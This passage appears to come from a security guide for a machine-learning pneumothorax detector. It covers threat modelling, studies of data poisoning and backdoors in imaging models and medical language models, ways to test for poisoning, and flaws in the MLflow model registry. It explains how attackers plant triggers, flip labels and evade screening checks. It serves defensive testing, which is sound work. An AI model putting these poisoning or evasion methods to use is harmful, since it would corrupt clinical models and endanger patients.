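Microsoft developed STRIDE, a checklist of six types of threat: spoofing (impersonation), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A team applies the relevant categories to each element of the data flow diagram. *Enhancing Software Supply Chain Security Through STRIDE-Based Threat Modelling of CI/CD Pipelines* (2025) applies STRIDE to automated build and release systems. In these systems, an attacker can tamper with build scripts and deployment settings, and badly configured logs can expose access keys.

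Jaal and Bahsi used STRIDE to identify 18 threats to the machine-learning parts of their system, eight of them specific to machine learning. They then surveyed four experts, who agreed that the threats were relevant but named others, including insiders and backdoors. Jaal and Bahsi replied that these were not specific to machine learning, but accepted that insiders deserved another look and that backdoors could target model development. Four people from Jaal and Bahsi's professional networks cannot show how complete the list was, but their comments show that a team can apply STRIDE carefully and still miss an important attacker.

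MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, with case studies. It shows how attackers can combine steps, such as stealing a password and then replacing a model. After a team has made its own list of threats, it can use ATLAS and the threat types in AAMI CR515 to look for gaps.

Systems-theoretic analysis starts from the harm. It treats an accident as a failure of control, meaning that a person or component did not enforce a safety constraint. Its security version is called STPA-Sec. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) applies STPA-Sec to d-Nav, an insulin-dosing system. The analysis starts from dangerously low blood sugar and identifies giving too much insulin as the action that causes it. A language model then generates a nine-step attack through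 a vulnerable Wi-Fi router.

| Method | What a team would find in the detector | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | An editable label table, a replaceable model file, missing logs | Misuse of legitimate access, and the effect of altered labels on the model |
| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques and sequences of steps that the team had not considered | Weaknesses peculiar to its own contracts and hospitals |
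| NIST taxonomy | The difference between poisoning that lowers overall accuracy and poisoning that affects one group of patients | Stolen passwords and other conventional attacks, which Vassilev and colleagues leave to other taxonomies |
| Systems-theoretic analysis | How a missed flag reaches a patient, and which person or check should have prevented it | Any upstream stage that the team leaves out of its control diagram |

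STRIDE is the most practical starting point because it makes the team consider every element on the diagram. The team can then use the NIST taxonomy to make the machine-learning entries more precise. Systems-theoretic analysis is most useful for the few threats that could injure patients. Running all four methods in full would leave a small manufacturer with many duplicate entries to maintain.

### The University of British Columbia study

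Mitra and colleagues also used public records to study the security of machine-learning devices. They drew on FDA's list of authorised AI devices, manufacturers' premarket summaries, recall notices, MAUDE (FDA's database of adverse event reports) and two public sources on security flaws. They built language-processing tools to extract and cross-reference the records, which are mostly free text.

For more than 65% of the devices, the public summary either did not describe how the manufacturer assessed security risks or described a method that Mitra and colleagues judged inadequate. No summary mentioned a security risk assessment until 2014. These are summaries of longer submissions, so a manufacturer may have assessed security risks even if its summary omits the assessment.

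Mitra and colleagues found more than 1,460 adverse event reports on machine-learning devices from 2015 to 2024. About 92% concerned malfunctions and 7.8% injuries. The most common problem was poor image quality, with 421 reports, and another 103 described false negatives. They note that the root causes would need deeper investigation, so the figures do not show how many of the failures began in a model.

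A study of 15 devices judged 11 to be open to false data injection, in which an attacker feeds altered readings or images to a finished model. One was MammoScreen, which looks for breast cancer on mammograms and which an attacker might reach through a known flaw in an imaging archive server. The detector and its training both depend on similar archives. An intruder who altered X-rays in one of them could mislead the installed detector that day and corrupt the next quarter's training data.

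The study focuses on attacks at inference time, when a finished model processes a patient's data. Mitra and colleagues call these the easiest attacks to carry out and the hardest to detect. They cite an earlier study in which over 80% of adverse event reports on machine-learning devices involved problems with data acquisition. But those reports describe faults, and how often a fault occurs does not show how easily an attacker could cause it, or whether poisoning would be harder to notice. Their tool for generating attack steps also starts from a known technical vulnerability in a connected device. A contractor with a valid password could tamper with labels without such a vulnerability, so a manufacturer using the tool would have to analyse that threat separately.

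### Whether anyone has poisoned a marketed device

Mitra and colleagues describe no confirmed case of deliberate poisoning in a marketed medical device. The security recalls they discuss concern insulin pumps. One recall covered more than 64,000 pumps whose settings an unauthorised person nearby might have been able to change wirelessly. But they were not looking for poisoning, so their study cannot establish that it has never happened.

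The reporting system would also make an attack hard to recognise. Hospitals and manufacturers report what they see, and the most common problem labels in the study describe symptoms such as "False Negative Result". A poisoned detector would probably appear under that label, alongside devices with ordinary faults. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a survey of security in brain-computer interfaces, describes how an attacker could corrupt retraining so that safety-critical behaviour gradually worsens. Hospital staff could easily mistake this decline for drift.

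The lack of reported attacks is weaker evidence that none have happened if attacks are hard to recognise. If attackers had poisoned ten devices and each attack had a 50% chance of being recognised, the chance that all ten went unrecognised would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If each had a 5% chance, it would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Nobody knows the real figure, but the symptoms suggest it is low. The absence of confirmed cases is therefore some evidence against frequent, obvious sabotage, but very little evidence against careful poisoning.

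### Ranking risks without historical frequencies

Safety engineers who follow ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, consider how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. Past failure rates work well for estimating the probability of harm from wear and accidents. If a cable breaks in three of every 10,000 monitors this year, it will probably break at a similar rate next year. Past rates are less useful for predicting attacks, because an attacker chooses the time and target and can repeat a method once it works. If no poisoning attacks had been recorded, an estimate based on past rates would also put their probability at zero, however easy they were.

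FDA therefore recommends rating exploitability instead, and the manufacturer combines this with the severity of the harm. Before release, a manufacturer can assume the worst case or justify a lower rating. FDA warns that exploitability is likely to increase over a device's life, so a rating needs review after release. The agency leaves the scoring method to the manufacturer. The detector's team might use a simple scale:

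- **Exploitability** is high if someone with routine access and ordinary skills could carry out the attack, medium if it requires privileged access or specialist knowledge, and low if several independent safeguards would have to fail.
- **Severity** is minor if the patient needs no treatment, serious if the patient does, and critical if the harm could be permanent or fatal.

The team rates each threat before and after controls. FDA recommends assessing security risk separately from safety risk, and wants manufacturers to explain how they transfer risks from one assessment to the other. For the detector, the security team could pass on the hazardous situation "the model gives low scores to small pneumothoraces". The safety team would then assume that the attack had succeeded and estimate how often a missing flag would lead to injury. Frequencies are useful here because a reader study can measure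 how often radiologists find a small pneumothorax without help.

Information also has to flow back, since the FDA warns that a control for one kind of risk can create another. For example, if a security alarm automatically blocks an update that fixes a known clinical fault, hospitals may keep using the faulty model.

### A complete entry for the detector

Suppose the detector's 200,000 training images include 4,000 small pneumothoraces, and someone uses a contractor's account to relabel 1,200 of these, or 0.6% of all the images, as negative. The test set's 400 positive studies include 80 small pneumothoraces. A model trained on the correct labels flags 60 of these and 300 of the other 320, for an overall sensitivity of 90%. The poisoned model still flags 300 of the larger ones but only 44 of the small ones. Its overall sensitivity is 86%, which meets the manufacturer's requirement of 85%,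 but its sensitivity for small pneumothoraces has fallen from 75% to 55%.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Asset | The label table for the training and tuning images |
| Route | The contractor, or someone with the contractor's password, changes finished labels from positive to negative |
| Capability and goal | Control of labels; poor performance on one group of cases |
| Harm | The detector misses small pneumothoraces at every hospital. Treatment comes late, and in a patient on a ventilator the condition can quickly become fatal |
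| Rating before controls | Exploitability high, severity critical |
| Control | The database holds any change to a finished label until a radiologist employed by the manufacturer approves it. A log that the contractor cannot edit records every attempt. The contractor cannot open the test labels |
| Test of the control | In a copy of the database, a tester uses a contractor account to attempt 50 changes from positive to negative |
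| Pass criterion | No unapproved change reaches the training data, the log shows all 50 attempts with the old and new values, and an alert reaches the security team within one working day |
| Test of the model | Evaluators measure sensitivity separately on the 80 small pneumothoraces before each quarterly release |
| Pass criterion | The model flags at least 52 of the 80 |
| Rating after controls | Exploitability low, severity still critical |
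| Link to the safety file | Hazardous situation: low scores for small pneumothoraces |

Exploitability starts high because the account already has write access and the attacker needs no knowledge of machine learning. The control lowers it because an attacker would then need a second person's approval or a second stolen account. Severity stays the same because the control doesn't make a missed pneumothorax less dangerous. The team should enter the lower exploitability rating only after the control has passed its test.

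The figure of 52 is a compromise. If the 80 studies behave like independent samples, a model with a true sensitivity of 75% would fail about 2% of the time by chance, and one with a true sensitivity of 55% would pass about 5% of the time. The test would often miss a smaller fall, such as one to 68%. To detect that reliably, the manufacturer would need more small pneumothoraces in the test set.

The entry covers changes to finished labels. A dishonest contractor could also record the wrong answer at the first reading, and there would be no change to review at the approval step. This attack needs its own entry, with a second reader from another organisation as the control.

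### Common faults

The most damaging mistake in a threat model is to draw the outer boundary at the product's network interface. The diagram then shows the hospital network, the user accounts and the update server, with the machine-learning model marked as a trusted component. The threat model therefore includes only threats that enter at runtime, and the tests that the manufacturer derives from it cover only those threats.

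Other teams include the training environment but enclose all of it in one trusted zone, so their threat model covers outsiders but omits people who already have access. Another mistake is to write a single row for "data poisoning". A hospital that alters images and a contractor who alters labels have different access, so a control that stops one may not stop the other. The team therefore cannot give the combined row a meaningful rating.

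Some entries name a control that nobody can test. For example, "The contractor follows a security policy" doesn't describe anything a tester could attempt or a result they could record. Threat models also go out of date. If the manufacturer hires a new labelling firm between annual threat model reviews, the permissions change that day, and the team may approve several detector models before anyone checks what the new accounts can do.

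## Testing training data for poisoning

To test training data for poisoning, a manufacturer needs to know which alterations change a model's behaviour and how many records an attacker would have to alter.

### Poisoning as an optimisation problem

Training is an optimisation problem, and poisoning wraps a second one around it. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, set out the two levels:

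- **The developer's problem.** Given the clean records D and the attacker's records P, find the weights θ* that minimise the training error L(D ∪ P, θ). The symbol ∪ means that the developer trains on both sets together.
- **The attacker's problem.** Choose P, up to some maximum number of records, so that W(θ*) is as large as possible. W measures how well the trained model serves the attacker's goal.

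The attacker calculates W on clean records, because the goal concerns how the finished model performs on real patients. If the attacker wants the pneumothorax detector to miss small pneumothoraces, W could be the share of small pneumothoraces it misses. An attacker who changes existing labels faces the same problem, except that the altered records replace part of D.

To solve it, the attacker trains a model on a rough first set of poisoned records and works out how a slight change to each record would affect W. They make the changes that raise W, retrain, and repeat until W stops rising. This took Jagielski and colleagues a few minutes with small linear models. Each repetition takes far more computation with a neural network, so an attacker might settle for flipping labels or adding a mark to some images. Jagielski and colleagues also tried a statistical attack that needed little information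 about the training process. It took a fraction of a second but usually did less damage.

The attacker does not need the manufacturer's own data either. Jagielski and colleagues designed poisoned records using a substitute data set, and in most cases these did about as much damage as records designed using the real one. A team therefore shouldn't rate poisoning as difficult just because its training data are secret.

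### What poisoning can do to a model

**General degradation** raises the error rate on all kinds of cases. The ordinary performance test would probably reveal it, so the likely harm is a delayed release.

**Targeted errors** affect chosen cases and leave the rest alone, as when someone relabels small pneumothoraces as negative.

**A backdoor** causes errors only when its trigger is present.

**Clean-label poisoning** hides one of these attacks behind labels that look correct. The attacker adds a faint pattern to X-rays that really are negative and leaves their labels alone, so an independent radiologist who checked the training labels would agree with all of them. The model learns to associate the pattern with a negative finding, so the same pattern on a positive X-ray can later lower that X-ray's score.

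### Early experiments on drug doses and breast-cancer notes

Jagielski and colleagues tested their attacks on linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. One of their data sets held records of 5,700 patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The dose varies widely between patients, and the models predicted it for each patient from details such as genetic variants and other medicines.

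Jagielski and colleagues worked with a sample of 1,400 records. When poisoned records made up 20% of the training data, the dose predicted by one common type of regression changed by at least 139% for half the patients and by at least 359% for a tenth of them. At 8% poisoning, the change was about 75% for half the patients. Both 8% and 20% are large shares for an attacker to control, and a pharmacist would probably question a dose that had more than doubled. The experiments covered only general degradation and left targeted errors to later work, although the same equations describe both.

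In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BioGPT, a language model trained on biomedical literature, using 65,000 de-identified notes about breast-cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic. They then used a second language model to write poisoned training examples. Each example answered a medical question fluently but included a drug or term of the attacker's choice. One recommended mesna for pain instead of Tylenol.

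The poisoned models used the inserted terms much more often than the clean ones, but standard measures of fluency and of similarity to a reference answer differed little between them. Das and colleagues call the attack "clean-label" because the poisoned text is grammatical and relevant. However, an oncologist would know that mesna protects the bladder during some chemotherapy and does not treat pain, so the poisoning is much harder to hide from expert readers than from automated text scores. The study also used only one fairly small model and one disease.

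An attacker who can modify a model's weights doesn't need to poison its training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* inserted false biomedical facts into a model by changing 1.1% of its weights.

### Misinformation in medical language models

In 2025, Alber and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training data set for language models, according to a summary in AHRQ PSNet, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that they replaced 0.001% of the training tokens, which are words and word fragments. Harmful completions rose by 4.8%, while scores on the usual medical benchmarks did not change. In a data set of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% would be a million tokens of misinformation.

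Alber and colleagues also built a screen from a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of linked medical facts such as which drugs treat which diseases. The screen compares medical statements in a model's output with the graph and flags those it cannot match. Artsi and colleagues report that it caught 91.9% of the harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines the share of harmful content that a screen catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The two figures imply that roughly one flag in five was a false alarm.

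The screen examines what a finished model writes, so it cannot identify the poisoned documents. It would also have difficulty detecting a harmful answer made of true statements, such as one that recommends a real treatment for a patient who should not have it. An attacker who knew which facts the graph contained could write misinformation of that kind.

In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied fine-tuning using 1,200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. They had GPT-4 write a sound and a harmful answer to each of several questions about each patient. The harmful answers advised against a COVID-19 vaccine, prescribed ibuprofen with warfarin (a combination that can cause serious bleeding), or ordered unnecessary scans. The researchers used 1,000 notes for training and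 200 for testing.

The table shows how often two of the models made each recommendation after fine-tuning.

| Model | Recommendation | After clean fine-tuning | After poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | COVID-19 vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | Ibuprofen with warfarin | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o | MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | COVID-19 vaccine | 100% | 12.9% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | Ibuprofen with warfarin | 5.5% | 94.5% |
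| Llama-3.3 70B | MRI scan | 46.8% | 98.0% |

The poisoning was hard to detect from medical benchmark scores. On MedQA, a set of exam-style questions, GPT-4o scored 81.9% after clean fine-tuning on the vaccine task and 78.9% after poisoned fine-tuning. For the scan task, the poisoned version scored slightly higher than the clean one.

However, the poisoned models in the benchmark comparison had trained only on harmful answers. When Yang and colleagues mixed harmful and sound answers, harm increased with the share of harmful answers, and for CT scans and X-rays it levelled off only when that share reached about 75%. An attacker who can write that much of a fine-tuning set practically controls it, so the result is more relevant to a manufacturer that buys a fine-tuned model from an unfamiliar supplier than to one worried about a few bad records.

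Yang and colleagues also tried to detect the attack by paraphrasing each question before giving it to the model. For the fine-tuned GPT-4o, this cut the attack's success rate by an average of 43%. When they adapted the attack by including paraphrased questions in the poisoned training data, the reduction shrank to about 10% for GPT-4o and disappeared for Llama-3.3. They also found that the largest values in the weights added by fine-tuning grew with the share of poisoned data, which could be another sign of poisoning. But a manufacturer would need a clean version of the same model to know what size was normal.

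### When a count matters more than a percentage

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) reached a very different result about attack size in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Larger models received proportionately more clean text. The team mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

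When the training data included 250 poisoned documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the attack worked just as well when the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. When Souly and colleagues increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples still mainly determined whether the attack worked. Goh and colleagues cite an earlier fine-tuning attack that succeeded with 100 poisoned examples.

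The attack by Yang and colleagues probably needed such a large share of poisoned examples because the clean and poisoned examples gave opposite answers to the same questions, so each sound answer about vaccines counteracted a harmful one. A backdoor's trigger, by contrast, appears only in poisoned examples, so clean examples do not contradict what the model learns about it.

Suppose 200 of the detector's 200,000 training images carry a small mark and are wrongly labelled negative. If the manufacturer adds 100,000 clean images, the poisoned share falls from 0.1% to 0.067%, but every marked image is still labelled negative. The extra images teach the model nothing about the mark, so the number of marked images is a better guide to the risk than their share of the dataset.

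The contractor who relabels 1,200 of 4,000 small pneumothoraces alters 30% of them. If we assume, as a simplification, that this lowers the model's scores for similar images by 30%, a small pneumothorax that would have scored 0.65 scores about 0.46, which is below the detector's threshold of 0.5. If the manufacturer adds another 4,000 correctly labelled small pneumothoraces, the altered share falls to 15% and the score recovers to about 0.55. In this case, the danger depends on the percentage altered within the affected group, and the share of the whole data set, 0.6%, is a poor guide to it.

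The figure of 250 is not a safety limit for other models. Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours in text models, and did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive later safety training. Further training on clean text gradually weakened one of their backdoors. They also found that poisoned examples were less efficient when packed closely together, so an attacker may do better by spreading them out, which also makes them harder to notice.

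### Images, returned studies and federated updates

In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) measured how few poisoned images an attacker would need to plant a backdoor. They counted a backdoor as learned when its success rate was halfway between its lowest and highest values. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training photographs of animals and vehicles, three poisoned images were enough when the trigger was a conspicuous pattern covering 5% of the picture. A clean-label attack needed about nine, and a single-pixel trigger needed 97.

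These counts do not transfer to the detector. CIFAR-10 pictures are 32 by 32 pixels, while a chest X-ray has millions of pixels and a pneumothorax may occupy only a thin strip of them. The manufacturer has to measure the counts using its own images and training program.

**Returned studies.** Jagielski and colleagues argue that poisoning becomes easier when developers regularly update a model with incoming data. The detector's quarterly retraining carries this risk, because a clinician's account that can correct the detector's findings can also send back wrong labels. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest limiting how much each contributor can supply. The limit should cover each account's total records as well as its share in any one quarter. If 10,000 studies come back each quarter and one account may supply 0.5% of them, that account can add 50 studies in a quarter and 400 in two years.

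To test this route, the manufacturer can submit wrong corrections from a test account to an isolated copy of the pipeline and count how many reach the training set. It should also have independent readers check a random sample of genuine returned studies. The sample must include studies on which the detector and the radiologist agreed, since both may be wrong.

**Federated updates.** If the detector's five hospitals trained the model together, the coordinating server would average their weight changes, and each hospital would be 20% of the participants. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with 100 participants, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that an attacker needed to control 4% of them to plant a conspicuous backdoor, or 9% under more resistant training settings.

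The attacker in that study could change a participant's data but not its training program. A malicious hospital could change both. If the server takes a plain average of five updates, the hospital could multiply its own weight change by five to cancel out the division. The server can limit the size of each update, but an attacker who knows the limit can send smaller changes over many rounds.

The manufacturer can rehearse these attacks with a simulated hospital in an isolated system. The simulated hospital should send an oversized update, then one that stays within the size limit but was trained on false labels. Testers record what the server rejects and measure how the combined model handles small pneumothoraces and marked images. If the system hides individual updates to protect patient data, the server can examine only the combined update, and checks on a single hospital's data must be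 done at that hospital.

### Checking sources and custody

Testing should begin by establishing where the records came from, since later checks are hard to interpret without knowing it. For clinical notes, Goh and colleagues recommend documenting the source systems, the period covered, and the developers' curation and quality filters. They compare this to drug manufacturers' duty to disclose where their ingredients came from. They also propose extra scrutiny before clinical use for any training pipeline that outsiders cannot audit.

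For the detector, testers can choose 100 training images at random and trace each one back to a hospital archive. The provenance record should identify the export query, the person who ran it, every transfer, the readers who labelled the image and any later change. The hospital then computes a new hash from its archived copy. Removing patients' names changes the file, so the record should include a hash from before the removal, another from after it, and the version of the program that removed the names.

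Testers should also trace in the other direction, by choosing 100 studies from the hospitals' export logs and checking that each one reached the training set or has a documented reason for exclusion. An attacker can bias a model by selectively deleting records, and a check that starts from the surviving images would not reveal the deletions.

Finding no problems in a sample of 100 images does not rule out thousands of problems in the full set. If 6,000 images in a set of 200,000 (3%) had no valid history, a random sample of 100 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time. The manufacturer should therefore have software check the hashes and required fields for every record, and use the manual sample to check whether the records are true.

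Custody checks miss alterations made before the first hash. They also miss a false label entered by an authorised reader, because the label's history is complete and genuine.

### Attempting unauthorised changes

Testers next try to alter the data with accounts that should not be able to. The threat model's test of 50 label changes from a contractor's account covers one route. In a fuller test, they try to add, edit and delete records with every type of account, including expired ones. They also try bulk imports, direct database connections, cloud administration tools and restoring an old backup, since the labelling program's rules may not apply to these.

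The testers work in a copy with the same permission settings as the real system. They use the pass criteria from the threat model. After the test, they also compare hashes of the entire copy with those from before, because a system can display an error message and still save the change.

This test does not cover misuse of legitimate access, such as a false label at the first reading.

### Blinded relabelling

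In blinded relabelling, readers label a sample of images again without seeing the existing labels, the detector's scores or the reason each image was chosen. The readers should have no connection with the original labelling contractor. They also need the same instructions and supporting evidence that the original labellers had, such as a later CT scan, or many disagreements will come from the change in procedure.

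Suppose an attacker has altered 200 of the detector's 200,000 records. If the manufacturer draws n records at random, the chance of including at least one altered record is approximately:

1 − (1 − n/200,000)²⁰⁰

With n = 3,000, the chance is about 95%. On average, the sample would contain three altered records.

If readers notice the fault in only half of the altered records they examine, the chance of noticing at least one falls to about 78%, and the manufacturer would need to sample about 6,000 records to restore it to 95%. Honest labelling errors also make the malicious ones harder to identify. At an ordinary error rate of 2%, the sample of 3,000 would contain about 60 honest errors along with the three malicious ones. Investigators would have to compare access logs, labellers and dates to find out whether any of the errors had a common source.

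A random sample can estimate the overall error rate, but the manufacturer should add a second sample aimed at likely attacks. This could include every label that someone changed after it was final, and images labeled negative that an older, trusted version of the detector scores highly. The manufacturer should analyze the two samples separately, because the targeted one will contain more errors.

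An attacker who expects relabelling can choose borderline images on which honest radiologists often disagree. Relabelling also fails to detect clean-label poisoning because the readers will confirm the labels. Readers might notice a visible mark, but only if they are told to report unusual features as well as the diagnosis.

### Looking for outliers and duplicates

Software can search all 200,000 images for records that look unusual or fit poorly with the rest. Jagielski and colleagues tested several such methods on their regression models, with poor results. Huber regression reduces the influence of points far from the model's predictions, but in one test it produced an error more than three times that of the undefended model. Another method, RONI, rejects records that make performance worse when added to the training data. It can work against a single very harmful record, but not when an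 attacker spreads the damage over many records, each with a small effect.

Their own method, TRIM, fits a model, keeps the records with the smallest errors, and refits the model, repeating until the selection stops changing. In most of their experiments, the resulting error was within 1% of that of a model trained on clean data. This is strong evidence that TRIM works for linear regression under the attacks they tried. Using the same rule for the detector would be risky, because genuine small pneumothoraces are hard to recognise and will often have large errors. Removing them automatically could make the model worse at finding the cases that the manufacturer wants to protect. Software should send suspicious images to a radiologist instead.

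Duplicate checks look for copies of an image, including versions that someone has cropped, brightened or saved in another format. Two copies with different labels need immediate review. A group of near-identical images from one account may be an attempt to give a false example more influence. Hospitals also produce innocent duplicates, for instance by sending the same study twice.

Label flipping can defeat both kinds of check because the X-ray itself is ordinary and appears only once. An attacker who knows the screening rules can also keep each poisoned image just inside the normal range, or use a different patient's X-ray every time.

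### Comparing sites and labellers

Grouping the records by hospital, scanner, labeller and date can reveal small changes that look harmless one at a time. Suppose two labelling teams each read a random half of the detector's images and record the size of every pneumothorax. Each team should find about 2,000 small ones. If someone uses one team's account to relabel 1,200 of them as negative, that team's total drops to about 800, while the other team's stays near 2,000.

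An attack on only 200 labels would leave counts of 1,800 and 2,000, a difference of a little over three standard errors, which chance alone would rarely produce. The comparison is this sensitive because the teams read random halves of the same collection. If the teams read images from different hospitals, differences between patients could easily produce a 10% gap. Manufacturers that want to use this test should therefore assign images to labellers at random from the start.

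The detector's team can also train a comparison model without one hospital's or one labeller's records. If the comparison model is more sensitive to small pneumothoraces, the team has a reason to inspect the omitted records. The team should repeat the training several times with different random starting weights, since two models trained on identical data will differ slightly.

An attacker can evade the comparison of totals by spreading changes across several accounts. They can also mislabel one healthy image as a small pneumothorax for each small pneumothorax they mislabel as healthy, which leaves each team's count unchanged. Blinded relabelling is more likely to detect this second attack because the added changes double the number of wrong labels.

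### Auditing the training pipeline for backdoors

A backdoor audit measures how easily a training pipeline would learn a backdoor. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's method plants one that is very easy to learn, triggered by a pattern covering 5% of each image. They chose that size because an attacker willing to use such a large pattern could often fool an unmodified model with a similar patch and would not need to poison the training data. Most realistic backdoors use smaller or more complicated triggers, so they should require more poisoned records.

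For the detector, an audit could have five steps:

1. In an isolated copy, engineers add the pattern to a few positive X-rays and label them negative.
2. They train separate models with 0, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300 of these images, and repeat each run with different random starting weights.
3. They add the same pattern to positive images from the tuning set and count how many each model misses.
4. They find the number of poisoned images at which the miss rate is halfway between its lowest and highest values. If the rate rises from 10% to 100%, the halfway point is 55%.
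5. They change training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, and repeat the measurement.

The last step can force an attacker to poison more images. On CIFAR-10, better settings raised the number needed from three to 16, while accuracy fell from 89.3% to 86.5%. Pushing resistance much higher reduced accuracy far more. The resistant settings can also reduce accuracy on rare groups, as they did for cats when Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cat pictures from the training data. The detector's team would need to check sensitivity for small pneumothoraces before adopting new settings.

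The audit takes a lot of computation because each measurement requires training a new model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained 27 models for each audit and another 360 to search for resistant settings. This is reasonable when training takes ten minutes, but a manufacturer whose model takes a day to train would probably run a shorter audit once, then again after major changes to the program.

The audit measures resistance to a backdoor that the engineers planted. It works even if the data already contain another backdoor, so a good result does not mean that the existing data are clean. The audit assumes that the attacker controls some data but not the training program, and it does not cover attackers who design triggers from detailed knowledge of the model.

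Engineers can look for an existing backdoor by adding common marks to clean X-rays and checking whether the scores change. This works only if one of the marks is close enough to the real trigger. Souly and colleagues found that their poisoned models mostly behaved normally when the input contained a similar but different trigger. Testing ten kinds of corner mark and finding no change therefore gives little assurance that a different mark wouldn't activate a backdoor.

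### Planting harmless records in an isolated copy

The remaining test shows whether the screening works in practice. Someone outside the screening team adds artificial faults to a copy of the data, and the team applies its normal checks without knowing which records contain them. The planted records should not identify any real patient or contain an attack that would work on the released product.

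The copy must be isolated because a planted record that reached the real training set would poison the detector. It needs separate storage and accounts, with no connection that can write to the real training set. The tester keeps a sealed list of the planted records. Afterward, the manufacturer deletes the copy, searches the real data for every record on the list, and compares hashes of the real data taken before and after the exercise.

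Suppose the tester plants 60 records: 20 with flipped labels, 20 near-duplicates with conflicting labels, and 20 with a small mark in one corner. The team finds 54, so the detection rate is 90%. The Wilson interval shows how uncertain this estimate is. For a detection rate p, a sample of n and z = 1.96, its 95% limits are:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.9 and n = 60, the interval runs from about 80% to 95%. A manufacturer with this result has not shown that its checks meet a 90% detection requirement, since the true rate could plausibly be as low as 80%.

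The average can also hide poor detection of one type of fault. If the team found all the flipped labels and duplicates but only 14 of the 20 marked images, its detection rate for marked images was 70%, with an interval from about 48% to 85%. The manufacturer should set a pass criterion for each type of fault and plant enough records of each type to test it. It should also count how many ordinary records the team flagged. A screen that flags 20,000 ordinary records along with 54 planted ones would leave radiologists with more images than they could review.

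The 90% applies only to faults like those the tester planted. It is not the probability of catching a real attack, because an attacker may know the screening rules and choose records that avoid them. The manufacturer can measure the effect of that knowledge by running a second round in which the tester reads the rules before designing the faults. If the team finds only 33 of 60, detection has fallen to 55%, with an interval from about 42% to 67%. The lower result is better for the threat model of a labelling contractor, because the contractor's staff may have learned the rules by seeing which labels come back for review.

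## Testing model registries, pretrained models and software dependencies

Checks on the training data do not protect the later stages. An attacker can change a finished model in storage, tamper with the pretrained weights that engineers start from, or exploit a flaw in the software that trains the model. To test for these attacks, a manufacturer needs to know how its registry identifies the approved model's files.

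### How a registry links a version to its files

MLflow, an open-source platform for managing machine-learning work, includes a typical model registry. Each registered model has a unique name, such as "pneumothorax-detector". When an engineer adds a model under that name, the registry gives it the next version number and links it to its run, the record of the training session that produced it.

Engineers can attach tags to a model version, such as "validation_status: approved". They can also point an alias, which is a movable name such as "champion", at that version. When the release program fetches "champion", it gets whichever version the alias points to at that moment, so engineers can update the product or return to an earlier model by moving the alias.

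The weights and settings are ordinary files, and the version record holds their location. Approval of version 14 therefore depends on the files, the tag and the alias, and different accounts may be able to change each one. Tags are only labels, so the "approved" tag blocks nothing unless the manufacturer programs its release process to check it.

### How an attacker could misuse the registry

Someone who can write to the file storage can replace a model's weights without creating a new version, so the name, version number and approval tag stay the same. NVD's *CVE-2026-2651 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes an MLflow flaw that allowed this. In one server mode, MLflow did not properly check permissions on files uploaded in several parts, so a user could overwrite another user's files. The entry lists versions up to 3.10.1.dev0 as affected but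 gives the earlier 3.10.0 as the fix. A manufacturer running either version should attempt the overwrite on a test copy of its server.

**Moving the approval label.** An attacker who can move the alias can change which model version is released without access to the files. If the alias moves from version 14 to an experimental version 15, the release program will package version 15.

Suppose the manufacturer withdrew version 9 of the detector because it missed small pneumothoraces. An attacker can bring the fault back by pointing the alias at version 9, which still has genuine files, a valid signature and a record of past approval.

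Automated programs log in through service accounts, which can often add model versions and move aliases at any hour. An attacker usually has to steal a password or access key to use one. According to Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Tracking Server Artifact Handler Directory Traversal Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), MLflow did not check file paths properly, so an outsider with no account could run code as the service account without stealing either. A researcher reported the flaw in July 2025, and the public advisory appeared in February 2026. A manufacturer that updated MLflow only in response to public advisories would have had no warning for more than six months.

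Attackers can also falsify the records that show how a model was made. In MLflow from version 3.13.0 until the fix in 3.15.0, any user with an account could add false data-set records to another user's run, according to *CVE-2026-69146* (2026) in OSV, a public database of open-source vulnerabilities. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Mlflow package* explains that the flaw affected servers using MLflow's built-in password plugin. The developers had left only the data-set function off the list of actions that needed a permission check, so these servers correctly refused when a user tried to add a performance figure to another user's run. A tester who saw the server refuse one kind of forbidden change could easily have missed the flaw.

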